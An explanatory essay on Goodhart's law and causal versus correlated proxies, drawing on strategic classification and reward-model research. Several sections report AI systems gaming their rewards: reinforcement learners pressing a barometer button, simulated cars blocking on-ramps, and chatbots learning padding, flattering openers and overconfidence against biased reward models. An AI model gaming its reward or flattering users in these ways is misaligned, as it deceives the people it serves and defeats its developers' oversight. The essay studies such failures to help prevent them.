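# Causal and merely correlated proxies: when a metric's link to its target makes it hard to game

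## Targets, proxies and causal diagrams

A proxy, or metric, is a quantity that people measure and reward in place of a target, the thing they care about but cannot easily measure. For example, a school that wants its pupils to know algebra cannot observe their knowledge directly, so it sets an exam. The knowledge is the target and the exam score is the proxy. The optimiser is whoever or whatever acts to raise the metric, such as a pupil, a firm, a training process or an AI system.

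Optimising for a metric often makes it stop tracking its target, a tendency called Goodhart's law. Some metrics hold up better than others, and one argument is that a metric is harder to game when its target causes it than when the two are merely correlated. For example, knowledge of algebra causes a good exam score. The number of books in a pupil's home may also correlate with that knowledge, but the knowledge does not cause the books to be there. The argument therefore implies that the exam score should be harder to game than the number of books. To judge whether that is right, we need a precise definition of gaming and a few terms from the study of causation.

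### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. According to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart and his co-author Crockett asked in 1970 whether the quantity of money was a leading indicator of output and prices. The relationship looked quite stable at first, but it did not last. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording of Goodhart's conclusion, that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A blunter version from 1984 omits "tend to": when a government relies on a past regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse".

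Later writers applied the idea well beyond central banks. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Most people now quote the version "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) take as their starting point in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*. In both sentences, "target" means the metric people aim at, not the thing that matters behind it. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention Campbell's law, that the more an indicator counts in social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Campbell's law arguably came first and has more to do with people's motives.

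None of these sentences explains why the regularity should fail. Part of the explanation is that a positive correlation between a metric M and its target V in some body of reference data does not imply that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out this point in symbols. The correlation describes the cases that happened to occur, and the best policy for M may produce cases unlike any of them. The same work adds that this does not mean every proxy becomes harmful, or that optimizing a metric harder always makes the target worse.

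AI developers face this gap whenever they train a model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how they cannot train on the objective they have in mind, so they use a proxy reward built from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or programs that check the output. Early in training, a high reward correlates with real quality, but later the model can produce unfamiliar kinds of output whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

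### Gaming and improvement

Suppose a pupil's exam score rises by ten points. She may have learned more algebra, or she may have seen the questions in advance. The score alone does not distinguish the two, and everyday language does not define the difference precisely. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) provides a definition. The paper belongs to the field of strategic classification, which studies what people do when they know the rule a computer will use to judge them.

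Their running example is a software company that filters job applicants with a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Among other things the classifier counts open-source contributions, meaning code that the applicant has written for public projects. An applicant with features $x$ can take some action $a$ that changes those features, and the action costs her something. Miller and colleagues assume that she picks the action with the best balance of benefit and cost, the one that maximises

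$$f(x+a) - c(a;x),$$

where $f$ is the classifier's verdict and $c$ is the cost. She cares about the verdict. The company cares about her engineering skill, which the authors call the true label and write as $Y$.

Gaming is a response that changes the prediction but not the true label, while improvement changes both. In terms of metrics, gaming raises the metric without raising the target, and improvement raises the metric through an action that also raises the target. For example, a pupil who memorises leaked questions games the exam, while one who works through the chapter improves.

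The formal version compares two averages:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ after people adapt to } f\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y\,].$$

If $I(f)$ is above zero, the classifier gives an incentive to improve, and otherwise it gives an incentive to game. This is coarser than the verbal definition in two ways. It counts both rules that leave skill unchanged and rules that reduce it as incentives to game. And because $I(f)$ is an average over the whole population, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even when many people game it. Miller and colleagues also give a version for a single individual, which addresses the second problem.

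The definition is hard to apply because $Y$ after adapting is a counterfactual. It is the skill this applicant would have had if she had changed her features, given what they were before. Intuition is unreliable here. Miller and colleagues cite a field study by Gubler, Larkin and Pierce that found evidence that an attendance award lowered productivity, even though rewarding employees for turning up on time might be expected to raise it.

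"Gaming" also sounds like an accusation, but the formal definition doesn't imply wrongdoing. In this literature, "good" and "bad" usually mean good and bad for whoever operates the system, as Miller and colleagues admit. They cite work by Jenna Burrell and others arguing that people may have a legitimate interest in controlling a rule used to judge them, however their behaviour is labelled.

### Causal diagrams and structural equations

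Counterfactuals of this kind need a model of what causes what. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which Miller and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has a picture and a set of equations. In the picture, the causal diagram, each quantity is a node and an arrow runs from A to B when A helps to determine B. Each node also has an equation that gives its value from the nodes with arrows into it plus a random term for everything the model leaves out:

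$$X_i = g_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i).$$

Here $\mathbf{PA}_i$ are the "parents" of $X_i$, the nodes that point to it, and $U_i$ is the random term.

The algebra pupils make a small example, with invented numbers. Let $P$ be the years of schooling that a pupil's parents had beyond the compulsory age, $H$ her weekly hours of study, $B$ the number of books at home, $K$ her knowledge of algebra in points and $S$ her exam score. $P$ and $H$ come from outside the model. The rest follow these equations:

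$$B := 30P + U_B$$
$$K := 4H + 3P + U_K$$
$$S := K + U_S$$

The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and never the reverse. Studying raises knowledge, and parents' schooling raises knowledge and fills the shelves. Knowledge raises the score, with some luck on the day. $B$ does not appear in the equation for $K$, so in this invented world books at home do nothing for algebra. (In the real world they might, and then the diagram would need another arrow.)

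Suppose a researcher surveys these pupils. Leaving the random terms aside, each extra year of parental schooling comes with 30 more books and 3 more points of knowledge, so the researcher can correctly predict that pupils with ten more books know about one point more algebra. Now suppose a charity delivers ten books to every home. The delivery replaces the equation for $B$ with one that fixes $B$ at its new value, and it changes nothing else in the model. Parental schooling and $K$ therefore stay the same.

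Someone who sees a high value can learn about its causes from it. Setting the value, which is called an intervention, overrides those causes, so the value stops carrying information about them, and any resulting change can only travel forwards along the arrows. If a tutor gets a pupil to study five more hours a week, the intervention is on $H$, and it adds twenty points of knowledge, which then add twenty points to the score. If a clerk types a higher mark into the register, $S$ goes up but $K$ doesn't change. The clerk has used a bypass, a route by which an optimiser can raise a metric without passing through the target.

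In these models, Miller and colleagues allow no loops in the diagram and assume that the random terms are independent. If a good mark encourages a pupil to study harder, there is a loop from score to hours to knowledge and back to score. A modeller has to remove it by separating the variables by date, so that this term's score affects next term's hours.

*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness*, a blog post by Mateusz from the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes three kinds of error in a causal diagram: errors about which arrows exist, about the functions (such as whether the fortieth hour of study teaches as much as the fourth), and about the spread of the random terms. It also claims that all Goodhart problems stem from misunderstanding the causal relationships between what one does, what one wants and what one measures. This claim is less bold than it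 sounds, because a full diagram contains every arrow, function and probability that bears on the outcome. A decision-maker who had all of it right, and had time to calculate, could be wrong about little else. The classification is useful mainly as a checklist of possible errors.

### Where a metric can stand

In a causal diagram, a metric can be in one of four basic positions relative to its target. The names in brackets are the family terms people often use for the nodes.

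| Position of the metric | In the algebra example | If someone sets the metric directly to a higher value, does knowledge rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream: a cause of the target (parent) | Hours of study | Yes, as long as further hours still teach |
| Downstream: an effect of the target (child) | Exam score | No |
| Common-cause: a third factor causes both (sibling) | Books at home | No |
| No causal link (disconnected) | Letters in the pupil's surname, if they happen to correlate with knowledge in one small class | No |

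All four can show the same correlation with knowledge in a survey. The correlation with the number of letters in a surname arose by chance, so it will usually disappear when the next class is surveyed. Data from ten thousand more pupils would confirm that hours, scores and books all correlate with knowledge, but would not make the direction of the arrows any clearer.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with job applicants. Suppose people who contribute more to open-source projects are better engineers. In one causal diagram that fits, the arrow runs from skill to contributions, because better engineers are more likely to contribute. In another, the arrow runs from contributions to skill, because writing public code is good practice. An applicant who contributes more to please the classifier becomes a better engineer only if the second diagram is correct.

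A real metric can hold more than one position in a causal diagram. For example, contributing code may both reflect skill and build it. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi distinguish the classic case of a confounder (a common cause) from two more elaborate structures, one they call "mirror confounding" and a cascading one. They conclude that the metric and the goal can diverge when a system learns without taking the causal structure into account.

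### Four ways a proxy can fail

A mistake about the causal arrows is one of several reasons a proxy can fail. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant sorted these failures into four types. *New paper*, his summary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, illustrates each type with height and basketball.

- **Regressional:** whoever selects on a metric selects partly for the target and partly for the difference between the two, so a random seven-foot man is probably a worse player than the best player, who stands 6 feet 3 inches.
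- **Extremal:** at extreme values of the metric the usual relationship may no longer hold, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal:** when the correlation does not come from the metric causing the goal, raising the metric may do nothing for the goal, as when someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- **Adversarial:** people with aims of their own learn what the metric is and bend it towards those aims, as aspiring professionals do when they lie about their height.

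Regressional and extremal failures can arise from selection alone, which means choosing among existing cases by their metric. Manheim and Garrabrant represent selection as a regulator who sets a threshold and admits only the cases at or above it. Causal failure requires an intervention, in which someone acts to change a case's metric.

A school could fill its mathematics club by counting the books in each pupil's home. In the invented world above, this works tolerably well because homes with many books tend to have parents with more schooling, whose children know more algebra on average. The books themselves have no effect on algebra, but that doesn't matter as long as the school only counts them and doesn't change how many there are.

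Suppose the school announces the rule for next year. Families buy second-hand books in bulk, and the count stops predicting much. The school is still only selecting, but the families are intervening, and their interventions change the school's data before it makes its choice. Whether selecting on a metric is safe therefore also depends on whether the candidates know the rule, can act on it and think it worthwhile. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models this sequence. A statistician fits a prediction rule to clean data, and the people who later face the rule alter their features at a known cost. In this model, penalised regression, a common method that keeps the weights in a prediction rule small, gives biased predictions.

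Selecting on a metric has drawbacks even when nobody cheats. In the algebra equations, the score is knowledge plus luck. If both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with equal spread, a pupil who scores 20 points above the average is on average only 10 points above it in knowledge, and luck accounts for the rest. The school will therefore overestimate her, but it will still do better to admit her than a pupil with a lower score. Manheim and Garrabrant say that in their own simple model, too, the expected value of the goal above a high threshold is lower than the metric suggests but higher than it would be without the threshold.

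That reassurance can fail when luck produces very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how often very large errors occur. If marking software randomly adds a few hundred points to one paper in a thousand, a school that picks the single top scorer out of ten thousand will almost certainly pick someone whose score was inflated by the error, and the harder it selects, the less the result depends on knowledge. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a benign regime, in which the goal has the heavier tail and selection stays useful, from a weak regime, in which further selection achieves nothing, and a strong regime, in which it lowers the expected goal. So selecting on a metric can do harm even when nobody intervenes and every arrow in the causal diagram is where it should be.

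Mateusz draws this border differently, treating regressional failure as a case where the intervention affects the measure both directly and through the target. That definition fits a pupil who learns some algebra and also picks up some exam tricks, but it fits the school with the faulty marking software poorly, since nobody there has intervened on anything. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition covers both cases because noise alone is enough to meet it.

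### The puzzle

According to the argument for causal proxies, a good metric is one that the target causes. By this standard, an exam score is a better proxy for knowledge than the number of books at home, because knowledge causes the score. The table above nevertheless groups exam scores with books and surnames, because directly setting a score to a higher value does not increase knowledge.

Garrabrant's own description of causal failure also counts against the argument. The model in MIRI's summary covers two structures, one in which a third factor causes both metric and goal and one in which the goal causes the metric. The argument recommends the second. Miller and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the job applicants, whose extra contributions are wasted if skill causes contributions. On the face of it, both works support using upstream metrics, such as hours of study, and give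 no reason to prefer a downstream metric to a common-cause one.

Garrabrant's description applies only when someone raises the metric "through some mechanism that does not involve" the goal. It leaves open how easily a pupil who wants a better score can find such a mechanism.

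## Metrics that are only correlated with the target

Families can easily raise the number of books at home by buying more. Only parental schooling connects that number to knowledge, so raising it without changing parental schooling does not increase knowledge.

### Why a common cause is not enough

Suppose the school offers scholarships to pupils with many books at home. In the invented world of the algebra pupils, where $B := 30P + U_B$ and $K := 4H + 3P + U_K$, a family that wants a scholarship has these options:

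| Action | Change in books | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil studies one more hour a week | 0 | +4 |
| The family buys 30 books | +30 | 0 |
| The parents complete one more year of schooling | +30 | +3 |

The extra hour of study teaches the pupil the most but does not help the family win the scholarship. More schooling for the parents would raise both the number of books at home and the pupil's knowledge, but a year at college costs far more than thirty second-hand books, so few families will choose it to win a scholarship. The scheme may even lower knowledge, because money spent on books cannot also pay for a tutor.

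The same holds for any common-cause metric. Let $C$ be the shared cause, $W$ the target's other causes, and $a$, $b$ and $d$ positive numbers:

$$M := aC + U_M$$
$$V := bC + dW + U_V$$

Adding one unit of $W$ raises the target $V$ by $d$ without changing the metric $M$, while a direct change to $U_M$ affects only the metric. Only $C$ appears in both equations. An optimiser who wants a high $M$ will therefore raise $V$ only if working on $C$ is the easiest way to raise $M$. Even then, the optimiser has no reason to work on $W$, which may be the easiest way to raise $V$. An exam score is better in this respect because it rises with knowledge, whether that knowledge came from parents or from study.

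The correlation also weakens as families respond. In the original survey, ten more books predicted about one more point of knowledge. Suppose families now buy books in amounts that have nothing to do with their schooling or their children's knowledge, and that these purchases add as much variance to the counts as schooling did. The slope that predicts knowledge from books becomes

$$\frac{90\,\mathrm{Var}(P)}{900\,\mathrm{Var}(P) + 900\,\mathrm{Var}(P)} = 0.05,$$

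so ten more books now predict only half a point. The school can re-estimate its rule every year, but if the buying continues, each new estimate will give the count less weight.

### Where the intervention lands

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal failures into three subtypes according to which node someone changes.

In a *shared cause intervention*, the regulator sets a factor X that causally affects both the goal and the metric. Their example is a pair of tests whose scores correlate. A teacher drills pupils in general test technique, which affects both scores. The scores then correlate less, because only other factors still make pupils' scores differ. The intervention need not harm the goal. If a government gave every parent in the algebra example the same long schooling, most pupils would know more, but the remaining differences in book counts would come from $U_B$ alone and would no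 longer predict who knows algebra.

In an *intermediary intervention*, the goal affects X, and X affects the metric. For example, a pupil's knowledge affects what she writes on an exam, which affects her score. If a teacher dictates the answers, her score rises and no longer depends on what she knows.

*Metric manipulation* means setting the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. The previous relationship between the goal and the metric makes no difference.

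Manheim and Garrabrant describe these as actions by the regulator, but an incentive can lead other people to take them. In what they call a cobra effect, an agent changes a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved in the regulator's original data. The book-buying families fit this description. Before the scholarship, nobody bought books to raise the count, so the survey could not have shown how much such purchases would matter.

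A regulator who understands the diagram can still cause such a failure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills. The windmills slow the wind, and enough of them will make the model inaccurate. A regulator who overlooks a shared cause can also lose information without intervening. If all the parents at a school had the same schooling, book counts and knowledge would be uncorrelated among its pupils, and the school would learn nothing from counting books.

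### A learning agent that pressed the barometer

Machine learning systems can confuse prediction with causation even when their reward is exactly what the designer wants. Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, shows this with a toy problem in which a dog wants to go for a walk. Air pressure, which the dog cannot see, affects both the barometer in the house and the weather in the next period. High pressure brings sun and low pressure brings rain, each nine times in ten. The barometer is right nine times in ten, but it has a button that sets its reading to "high".

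At each step the dog can wait, press the button, leave with a coat or leave without one. It earns 8 points for leaving without a coat in the sun and 4 for leaving with one in the rain. It loses 8 points if it leaves with a coat in the sun or without one in the rain, and it loses 1 point each time it waits or presses the button.

With these numbers, if the reading is high without the dog pressing the button, the chance of sun is 82 per cent and a walk without a coat is worth 5.12 points on average. In the first version of the problem, pressure in one period is independent of pressure in the next. The chance of sun after the dog presses the button is therefore 50 per cent, and the same walk is worth zero. The best strategy is to wait for a high reading without pressing the button.

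Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and A2C, which learn from rewards by trial and error, ten times each. In all ten runs, DQN learned to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat, averaging 2.05 points. A2C waited for a high reading in all ten runs and averaged 4.15. When Ashton made the pressure visible, DQN found the best strategy every time. In a second version, where pressure tended to persist, DQN again pressed the button in every run, and A2C again found the best strategy in every run.

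Ashton hypothesizes that the difference comes from how the algorithms use experience. DQN learns from stored past steps, which include the barometer reading but not whether a button press produced it. Good walks after genuine high readings would therefore raise the estimated value of all high readings, including those the dog created. A2C learns only from the strategy it is currently following, so it wouldn't mix the results of pressing with the results of waiting. Ashton adds that giving the agent its own past actions as input might solve the problem.

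DQN's mistake fits the conclusion of Majka and colleagues that ignoring causal structure can make the metric diverge from the goal. Their causal structures include the features a model learns from and any hidden variables. In Ashton's problem, these would be the barometer reading and the air pressure, respectively. But ignoring causal structure doesn't always lead to this error. A2C had no causal model either, and it chose well in all twenty runs with hidden pressure.

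### Length and formatting in reward models

AI developers meet the common-cause problem most often in reward models. To train a chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects pairs of answers and asks people which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer $A$ to a question $Q$ a score $r(Q,A)$. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns two scores into a probability:

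$$P(A_1 \text{ preferred to } A_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(Q,A_1) - r(Q,A_2))}}.$$

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The formula fits people's choices regardless of their reasons, so any feature that helps predict a choice can raise the score.

Answer length is the best-known example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes it as a possible common-cause problem. Informativeness may make answers both longer and better, so the reward model learns to use length. Optimising against that model then produces longer answers that are no better, because padding an answer is usually easier than finding more information.

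Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a direct causal arrow from length to the human label, because annotators may favour long answers for their length. Length can then increase approval without improving quality. More comparisons from the same annotators would not help, since they would contain the same bias.

Formatting creates similar problems. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures it by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and the asterisks that produce bold text. A chatbot can add any of these to a wrong answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports a strong length bias in reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning, although one might expect content to matter more in those models.

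Recent reward models still have such biases, though not always in the expected direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. For each question they took a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

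An older model picked the short correct answer no more often than chance, but often picked the padded one. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models penalised length so much that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues also found that accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty, so training a chatbot against such a model rewards it for sounding sure.

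### Training reward models on the causes of quality

One response is to build causal knowledge into the reward model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts with a causal diagram in which some attributes of an answer, such as factuality and relevance, determine its quality, while others, such as length and formatting, are only correlated with people's preferences. Its method, Crome, creates extra training examples that teach the reward model to tell the two kinds of attribute apart.

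A language model first lists the attributes that should matter for a given question. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, such as factuality, while changing as little else as possible. The reward model trains on the original and the rewrite, with the better version labeled as preferred. The rewrite imitates an intervention on one cause of quality.

Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer helps with that question, so the pair counts as a tie, and training pushes their scores together. If one answer is longer or has more bold text, the reward model learns not to reward that difference alone. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance, which is useful because there may be many.

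Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a reward model that compares answers in pairs, Crome scored 87.84 per cent, compared with 81.22 for ordinary training and 82.54 for RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial training pairs. The largest gains over RRM were on safety questions (74.70 to 87.14) and reasoning (87.27 to 94.39). With Bradley-Terry scoring, Crome gained an average of 2 points over RRM but lost 3.32 points on difficult chat questions. On a benchmark that rewords inputs without changing their meaning, Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change.

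They also used the reward models to choose the best of N answers from a chatbot, and asked GPT-4 to compare the choices. When N was 4, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28.08 per cent of cases and the ordinary reward model's choice in 13.85 per cent, with ties in the rest. When N was 32, the figures were 44.79 and 21.88 per cent. Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice about two-thirds of the time at both values of N, so Crome's advantage stayed about the same under stronger selection. This is encouraging, but choosing the best of 32 answers is a mild test compared with reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself and can lead it to answers that would almost never appear in a sample of 32. GPT-4's verdict is also a proxy, and may have some of the same biases as the reward models.

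Crome also depends on a language model to identify what causes quality. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the RewardBench average was 85.15, still above RRM's. The method evidently doesn't need the strongest available model, but it would still pass on any mistake the model makes about which attributes matter.

Wang and colleagues instead start with a feature known to be irrelevant, such as length. They want the reward model to be *counterfactually invariant* to that feature, meaning that an answer would get the same score if its length were different and everything length does not affect stayed the same. Pairs of answers that differ only in this way are hard to produce, so they sort answers into bands by length and add a penalty to training when the distribution of scores differs between bands. A "conditional" version applies the penalty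 separately to the answers people preferred and those they rejected.

In one experiment, researchers deliberately built a false correlation into the data. The phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred answer 80 per cent of the time and the rejected answer 20 per cent of the time. They then trained chatbots against each reward model and drew 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers showed the flattering pattern on 92.67 per cent of questions. The conditional version reduced this to 19.78 per cent, and the unconditional version reduced it to 62.64 per cent.

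Removing a correlation can also reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained models to judge whether reviews were positive, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept. For restaurant reviews that mentioned price, the conditional version cut the measured bias from 18.88 to 0.52 and raised accuracy from 71.47 to 99.04 per cent. For film reviews that mentioned music, it cut the bias from 13.49 to 2.86 but lowered accuracy from 73.98 to 55.73 per cent. The unconditional version reduced the bias for those film reviews only to 9.52, but it raised accuracy to 88.35 per cent.

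Equal score distributions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance in their causal diagram. Under a different diagram, requiring them can also be too strict. If informative answers really are longer, an ideal score would still be higher on average for long answers, and a penalty that equalizes the distributions across length bands would remove some of the credit for information.

### Suppressing one correlate can strengthen another

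A shared cause often has many effects. Informative answers may be longer, better organised and more confident, and a reward model can learn to use all these features. If a developer removes one of them from the reward, the chatbot can still exploit the others.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed this in a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward,

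$$r'(Q,A) = r(Q,A) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100},$$

where $n$ is the length of the answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and compared $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8 over four training runs each. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. It also made the chatbot overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, although its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at the level they had before training, so the penalty was responsible.

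This also limits what we can learn from benchmarks such as RewardBench, which score a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can distinguish a real fix from one that moves the bias to another feature or one that overcorrects. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer, because the difference appears only in answers the chatbot produces after training. They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported the evidence needed to certify success. They recommend optimising at least two starting chatbots against the corrected reward, then reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness.

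Some biases are also harder to remove than others. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward model's activations that separates padded answers from concise ones, and deleted it. This narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers without lowering baseline accuracy. A similar deletion reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty, but the method did not work against biases toward flattery or a particular model's writing style.

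### Keeping the correlation by staying close to it

A developer may not need to measure the causes of quality if the chatbot stays close to the behaviour in which the correlation was observed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) develops this position. In the paper, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the *base policy* represents ordinary behaviour before optimisation. A reward is an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

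For example, a designer of self-driving cars might use average speed as a proxy for short journey times. The two correlate well under ordinary driving. But when Laidlaw and colleagues optimised average speed in a traffic simulator, the cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Motorway traffic moved freely, which raised the average speed, but drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps this way, so the correlation under ordinary driving gave no information about its effects.

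Their main theorem limits how much damage such a discovery can do. Write $J(\pi,R)$ for the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less, and $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ for its average proxy reward. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

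The term $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. Suppose $r$ is 0.6 and $\chi^2$ is 1, so the square root is 0.8. If the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least $(0.9 - 0.8)/0.6$, or about 0.17 standard deviations. If the proxy has risen by only 0.7, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. A developer can therefore optimise the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the penalty should be smaller when the correlation is stronger.

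The theorem contains no assumption about causes, so it also covers common-cause proxies. It does require that the new policy only do things that the base policy sometimes does. The optimiser can therefore make rare behaviour more common but cannot add new behaviour, so this kind of optimisation is more like selection than intervention.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings: the traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a simulator of diabetes patients who need insulin, a chatbot, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the true reward in each setting's own units, where higher is better. The "best penalty" column shows the result for the most successful of the penalties they tried.

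| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every setting, optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy, while optimising it with a suitable penalty did better. For the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. They did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

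The final column shows that the penalty also limits improvement. The best penalised policy achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin simulators, but only about a fifth in the pandemic simulator. A penalty that keeps the optimiser near ordinary behaviour excludes unfamiliar good policies as well as bad ones, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee any improvement at all. The results may also overstate the method's performance somewhat, because the table reports the penalty strengths that gave the highest true reward. A developer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the strength in some other way.

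The kind of penalty matters too. RLHF normally uses a KL penalty, which limits how much the probabilities of individual actions change. In the insulin simulator, a policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, staying close to the base policy, and still leave patients with blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, as well as in its actions, worked better. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also cites work showing that a KL penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

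Developers can impose these penalties because they control training, but a school cannot hold families to their old book-buying habits, and an employer cannot stop applicants from finding new ways to look qualified. Even a strong correlation in past data gives little protection if the optimiser is free to try anything.

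## Metrics caused by the target, and when they resist gaming

A school or an employer usually cannot stop people from trying whatever they like to raise a metric, but it may be able to choose a metric that is hard to raise without also raising the target. The argument for causal proxies is that metrics caused by the target have this property.

### The argument for causal proxies

The argument has two premises:

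1. The target causes the metric, so a rise in the target raises the metric.
2. The optimiser can change the metric only by changing the target.
3. Therefore, if the optimiser raises the metric, the target has risen too.

The conclusion does follow. Write $T$ for the target, $M$ for the metric and $U$ for luck. The premises amount to

$$M = h(T) + U,$$

where $h$ increases with $T$ and the optimiser has no influence on $U$. If an action raises $M$ while $U$ stays the same, it must have raised $h(T)$, and therefore $T$. A pupil who can neither cheat nor change her luck has to learn algebra to get a better score.

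The two premises need different evidence. The first describes how the metric behaves in ordinary conditions, and a school can support it by teaching some pupils more algebra and checking that their scores rise. The second covers everything an optimiser might do, including things nobody has tried yet. Showing that knowledge causes exam scores therefore supports only the first premise.

The first premise is useful even by itself. As the comparison with book counts showed, it means that improving the target always improves the metric. Tutoring, sleep or a better teacher would raise the exam score if they raised knowledge, even if the school had never considered them.

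Downstream metrics have a related advantage in prediction. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) gives the example of a university that wants to admit the PhD applicants with the most research ability. Recommendation letters and earlier papers are effects of that ability, so they carry information about all its causes. These include causes that no application form records, which a score based only on coursework would miss.

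This partly explains why an exam score is a better metric than a count of books. A pupil who wants a higher score can get it honestly or dishonestly, and her choice depends on how much effort and risk each would involve.

### A thermometer held over a flame

The temperature of a room causes the reading on a thermometer, and this causal link is well understood. Suppose a landlord has to keep a flat at 20 degrees, and an inspector checks by reading a thermometer in the hall. The landlord can run the heating all day, or he can hold a match under the bulb just before the inspector arrives, which raises the reading but leaves the flat cold.

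This is a sound objection to any claim that being an effect of the target is enough. It leaves the first premise alone and refutes the second, which in its strict form is hardly ever true, because almost every effect has more than one possible cause. A useful version of the argument needs conditions that a real metric could meet, at least approximately:

1. The metric responds to the target.
2. No bypass is cheaper for the optimiser than the honest route.
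3. The metric responds to the whole target.
4. The optimiser cannot alter the measurement.

A broken thermometer fails the first condition. An algebra exam also fails it if the exam is so easy that every pupil already gets full marks, because learning more algebra would not change anyone's score.

The match violates the second condition because it costs far less than a day's heating. The inspector can make the reading harder to fake without changing the price of heating, for example by putting the thermometer in a locked cage, fitting several around the flat or arriving unannounced. With enough thermometers in enough places, the cheapest way to raise all the readings may be to warm the flat.

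Even then, a landlord whose only thermometer is in the hall could heat the hall and leave the bedrooms cold. He would really have improved only part of the target, which is why the third condition refers to the whole target.

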